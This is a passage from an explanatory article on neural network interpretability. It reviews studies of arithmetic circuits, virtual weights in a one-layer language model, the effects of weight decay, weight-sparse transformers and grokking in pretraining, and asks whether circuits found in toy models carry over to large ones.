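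In networks trained only on addition, the tokeniser affected whether circles developed. If it splits long numbers into blocks of three digits, the last block of the answer is the sum of the last blocks modulo 1,000. The network then has to learn modular addition, and it develops circles. If each number is a single token, the network can solve the task in other ways, and what it learns depends on the optimiser.

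Zhou and colleagues had seen something similar with single-token numbers. When they trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it developed no short waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, with errors that were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54%. When they gave it frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached 100% with all five random seeds. The architecture and task were the same, so the improvement came from the embeddings learned from text.

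### A one-layer language model, connection by connection

Most of what a language model does can't be checked against a formula. In their Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) therefore chose a model small enough for them to examine every connection. They trained this one-layer model, which has 2.9 million weights, on English text and code. They replaced its 1,024 neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the neurons' combined output with units that are rarely active.

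They then calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on the features, the logits and the attention pattern. These effects, called "virtual weights", are products of the model's matrices. There are about 331 million of them because every pair has its own weight instead of sharing the model's 256 dimensions.

Some of these connections make no sense. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, this connection can only make predictions worse. It exists because 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions, which causes the kind of interference seen in toy models of superposition. It does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it.

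Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effect on the model's predictions and removed the weights with the least effect first. The full model's cross-entropy loss was 3.38 nats (units based on natural logarithms), compared with 8.32 for guessing.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |
| 99% | large enough to compromise the model |

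Removing 70% of the virtual weights loses only about 0.2% of what the model gained over guessing, but it leaves 99 million. Many of them are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, removing a weight raised the average loss in 48% of cases. Just 2.4% of the weights might provide 90% of the benefit, but that would still be eight million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has.

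Nanda's toy transformer behaved quite differently, in that deleting everything outside its five frequencies improved it. Turner and colleagues suspect that their model would look sparser in a better basis, such as one that grouped tokens by language or part of speech. They may be right, since modular multiplication also looks diffuse until someone puts the numbers in the right order.

The researchers trained this model without weight decay, so the study can't show what decay would do. They also made only one pass through about 98 million tokens, and the loss was still falling at the end. Weight decay may not simply remove the interference, because the argument that it favours sparsity assumes that each path has its own weights. In this model, thousands of virtual weights depend on the same matrix entries, so shrinking one connection from "IN" to a wrong continuation would also change useful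 connections from the same token.

Even when a model's units are easy to name, interference can create millions of misleading connections between them. The connection from "IN" to "utions", for example, joins two known tokens.

### Varying weight decay in pretraining

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues varied λ during ordinary pretraining on web text, using models of up to 4 billion weights. They then examined how easily a classifier could extract information from the activations, how complex the attention matrices were, and how much the models overfitted.

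For the first, they trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews and to sort news articles by topic. Accuracy generally rose with λ at every layer and in every group of models. They measured the gap between validation and training loss in one of these groups, and it shrank steadily as λ increased.

The attention result is closer to the toy circuits. How strongly one position attends to another depends on the product of the query and key matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues had shown that a squared penalty on two such factors amounts to a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product, where each singular value is the strength of one independent channel through the matrix. This result is the matrix version of the toy argument about a two-layer path. The penalty should therefore remove weak channels, which reduces the product's rank, the number of channels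 it uses.

In models with 1 billion weights, weight decay of λ = 1 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product, while the usual λ of 0.1 left it close to full rank. The value matrices, which determine what information attention copies, barely changed at λ = 1. Stronger decay can therefore simplify part of a language model as the theory predicts, but the usual setting has little effect.

Low rank doesn't imply a clean circuit, because a matrix with half as many channels may still mix many features in each one. Similarly, a classifier can detect a topic from activations without showing how the model computed it. Han and colleagues did not isolate any circuits.

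In a model trained on 140 tokens per weight, raising the weight decay coefficient λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the validation loss only from 2.609 to 2.621. After further training on reasoning tasks, the model with λ = 0.3 performed better. Developers might therefore have a reason to use stronger decay even if they do not care about interpretability.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Weight decay makes weights smaller, but few reach exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

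The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still reach a chosen loss with every other part held at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary dense model with the same pretraining loss.

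The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A different circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to determine how many brackets should close a list. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, as did dense models of similar ability. This suggests the dense models may use a similar method, although their circuits are harder to isolate.

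Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models.

Another objection is that the small extracted circuits can be unfaithful, meaning that they don't work as the full model does. Turner and colleagues report that Drori found this when repeating the set-up. The search selects the smallest set of parts that performs the task, and those parts may perform it differently once everything else is fixed at its average. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting a circuit badly damages performance, so the circuits matter, but they agree that their method measures faithfulness imperfectly and that full confidence would need a stricter test.

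In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect and cases outside the rule accounted for no more than a quarter.

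| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model, Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, short stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, general text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models share an architecture and a training text, so comparing them isolates the effect of sparsity better than comparing Gao's model with Pythia. The share of readable weights is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. Even in the sparse model, nine out of ten nonzero weights have no reliable short rule, though some of them may have a role that takes more than one rule to describe.

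### Looking for grokking in pretraining

The toy results would be easier to transfer if language models also grokked, that is, if they replaced memorised answers with general circuits late in training. But it is difficult to say what grokking would mean for a language model. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that such a model sees most of its text about once. Its training loss may level off before it reaches the later documents, so a low loss on those already involves some generalisation. Researchers also judge language models on benchmarks that differ from the training task, so the usual comparison of training and test accuracy is invalid.

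*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work on large mixture-of-experts models for defining grokking using training loss and no validation data. It tests instead for delayed generalisation in grammar, using pairs of sentences where only one is grammatical. It also cites a 2025 argument that language models learn to copy in a grokking-like way as induction heads form. However, a late or sudden improvement is weak evidence that the model memorised first, because Nanda's small transformers also formed induction heads suddenly on fresh data.

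Nikankin and colleagues tested whether an earlier arithmetic mechanism was replaced during training. They examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 updates, from update 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which it was good at arithmetic, to update 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would remain in the final set already provided 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every checkpoint, which makes a separate memorising circuit unlikely, though one could have existed before update 23,000.

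Toy networks don't always show a delay either. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the range of model sizes that consistently grokked on modular tasks narrowed as the modulus increased. For moduli 193, 197 and 199, none of the sampled sizes showed a delay for every one of the ten random seeds.

### Do the settings explain the difference?

Researchers who expect the circuits found in toy models to appear in language models can cite the helix as evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models trained on general text naturally learn complex mathematical algorithms. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that the same kinds of circuit recur in sparse and dense models of different sizes. If so, researchers could use small, readable models as a guide to large ones.

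Nikankin and colleagues doubt that algorithms found in specialised toy models extend to general-purpose ones. Looking back on his modular-addition work, Nanda wrote that interpretation was unusually easy because the model was small and the task was a clean algorithmic one. He thinks the work mainly proved that a trained network can be reverse-engineered, and that people pay too much attention to the particular algorithm. Gao and colleagues also concede that capable models may carry out complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

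If the toy circuits are unrepresentative, the task is probably a bigger reason than the training settings. Modular addition has one exact solution that a few waves can express, while predicting text benefits from learning millions of small regularities. Turner's model still needed tens of millions of connections, and changing λ will not reduce English to a task with five key frequencies.

Data also has a large effect. Randomising the numbers in the training text removed the usable structure from a transformer's number embeddings, even though the architecture and optimiser stayed the same. Scale seems less important for this structure, since Fu and colleagues could read the last digit almost perfectly from the embeddings of models with 124 million to 671 billion weights. But those models differ in many other ways, and being able to read a digit from the embeddings reveals little about how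 a model adds numbers.

No one has yet measured how weight decay affects circuits. Han and colleagues varied λ but did not extract circuits. Gao and colleagues did extract them, but imposed sparsity by a method other than weight decay. Sager and colleagues came closest. In the language model with 30 million weights, they found that the older form of decay left far more neurons nearly unused than AdamW did. But they were comparing two forms of decay, and counting unused neurons doesn't show what the others compute.

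The missing experiment looks feasible. Researchers could pretrain otherwise identical models at λ = 0.1, 0.3 and 1, choose checkpoints with equal loss, and extract circuits for the same 20 tasks. They would also need to check that each circuit works the same way inside the full model as it does in isolation. The drop in query-key rank suggests attention circuits should be smaller at λ = 1, but the value matrices give little reason to expect a large change elsewhere.
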